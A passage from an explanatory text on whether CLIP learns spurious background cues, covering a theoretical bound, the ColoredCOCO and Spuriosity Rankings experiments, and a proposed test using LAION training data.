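where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For example, take $\sigma_o=1$, $\sigma_b=0.5$, $\mu=2$ and $p$ close to 1. The fraction is then $-1/2.5=-0.4$, and the error rate is at least 66%, which is worse than guessing.

The proof requires a nearly perfect correlation between object and background, and a background signal that is stronger and less noisy than the object's. Web data may not meet these conditions, since it also contains ducks on grass and polar bears in zoos. The theorem shows that matching images with captions doesn't by itself prevent a model from learning the background, but it doesn't show how much CLIP learned the background in practice.

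To test the idea on real networks, Wang and colleagues built ColoredCOCO, a dataset of nine kinds of object in which each kind had its own background colour in 80% of the training pictures. They fine-tuned CLIP on this dataset and tested it on pictures with the colours mixed up. Models trained with CLIP's contrastive method were no more robust than models trained on labels in the ordinary way, even when the captions also named the background colour. The cue's source is certain because the researchers added it themselves, but a plain colour is much simpler than a natural scene, and fine-tuning is not the same as CLIP's original training.

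*Spuriosity Rankings* also links reliance on spurious features to training data, in this case ImageNet. It kept CLIP's image encoder fixed and trained a new final layer on ImageNet's labels. This made the model significantly less robust on pictures without the usual spurious features, relative to its accuracy on pictures with them. Because the encoder was unchanged, the loss of robustness must have come from what the final layer learned from ImageNet.

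Researchers could test CLIP's own cues directly by starting with the training images. LAION's data is public, so they could count how often each animal appears on each background and check whether the counts predict CLIP's errors. They could then train one model on the original data and another on data with the backgrounds balanced for a few animals. If the drop in accuracy shrank in the second model only for those animals, the correlation between animals and backgrounds in the training data would be the cause.
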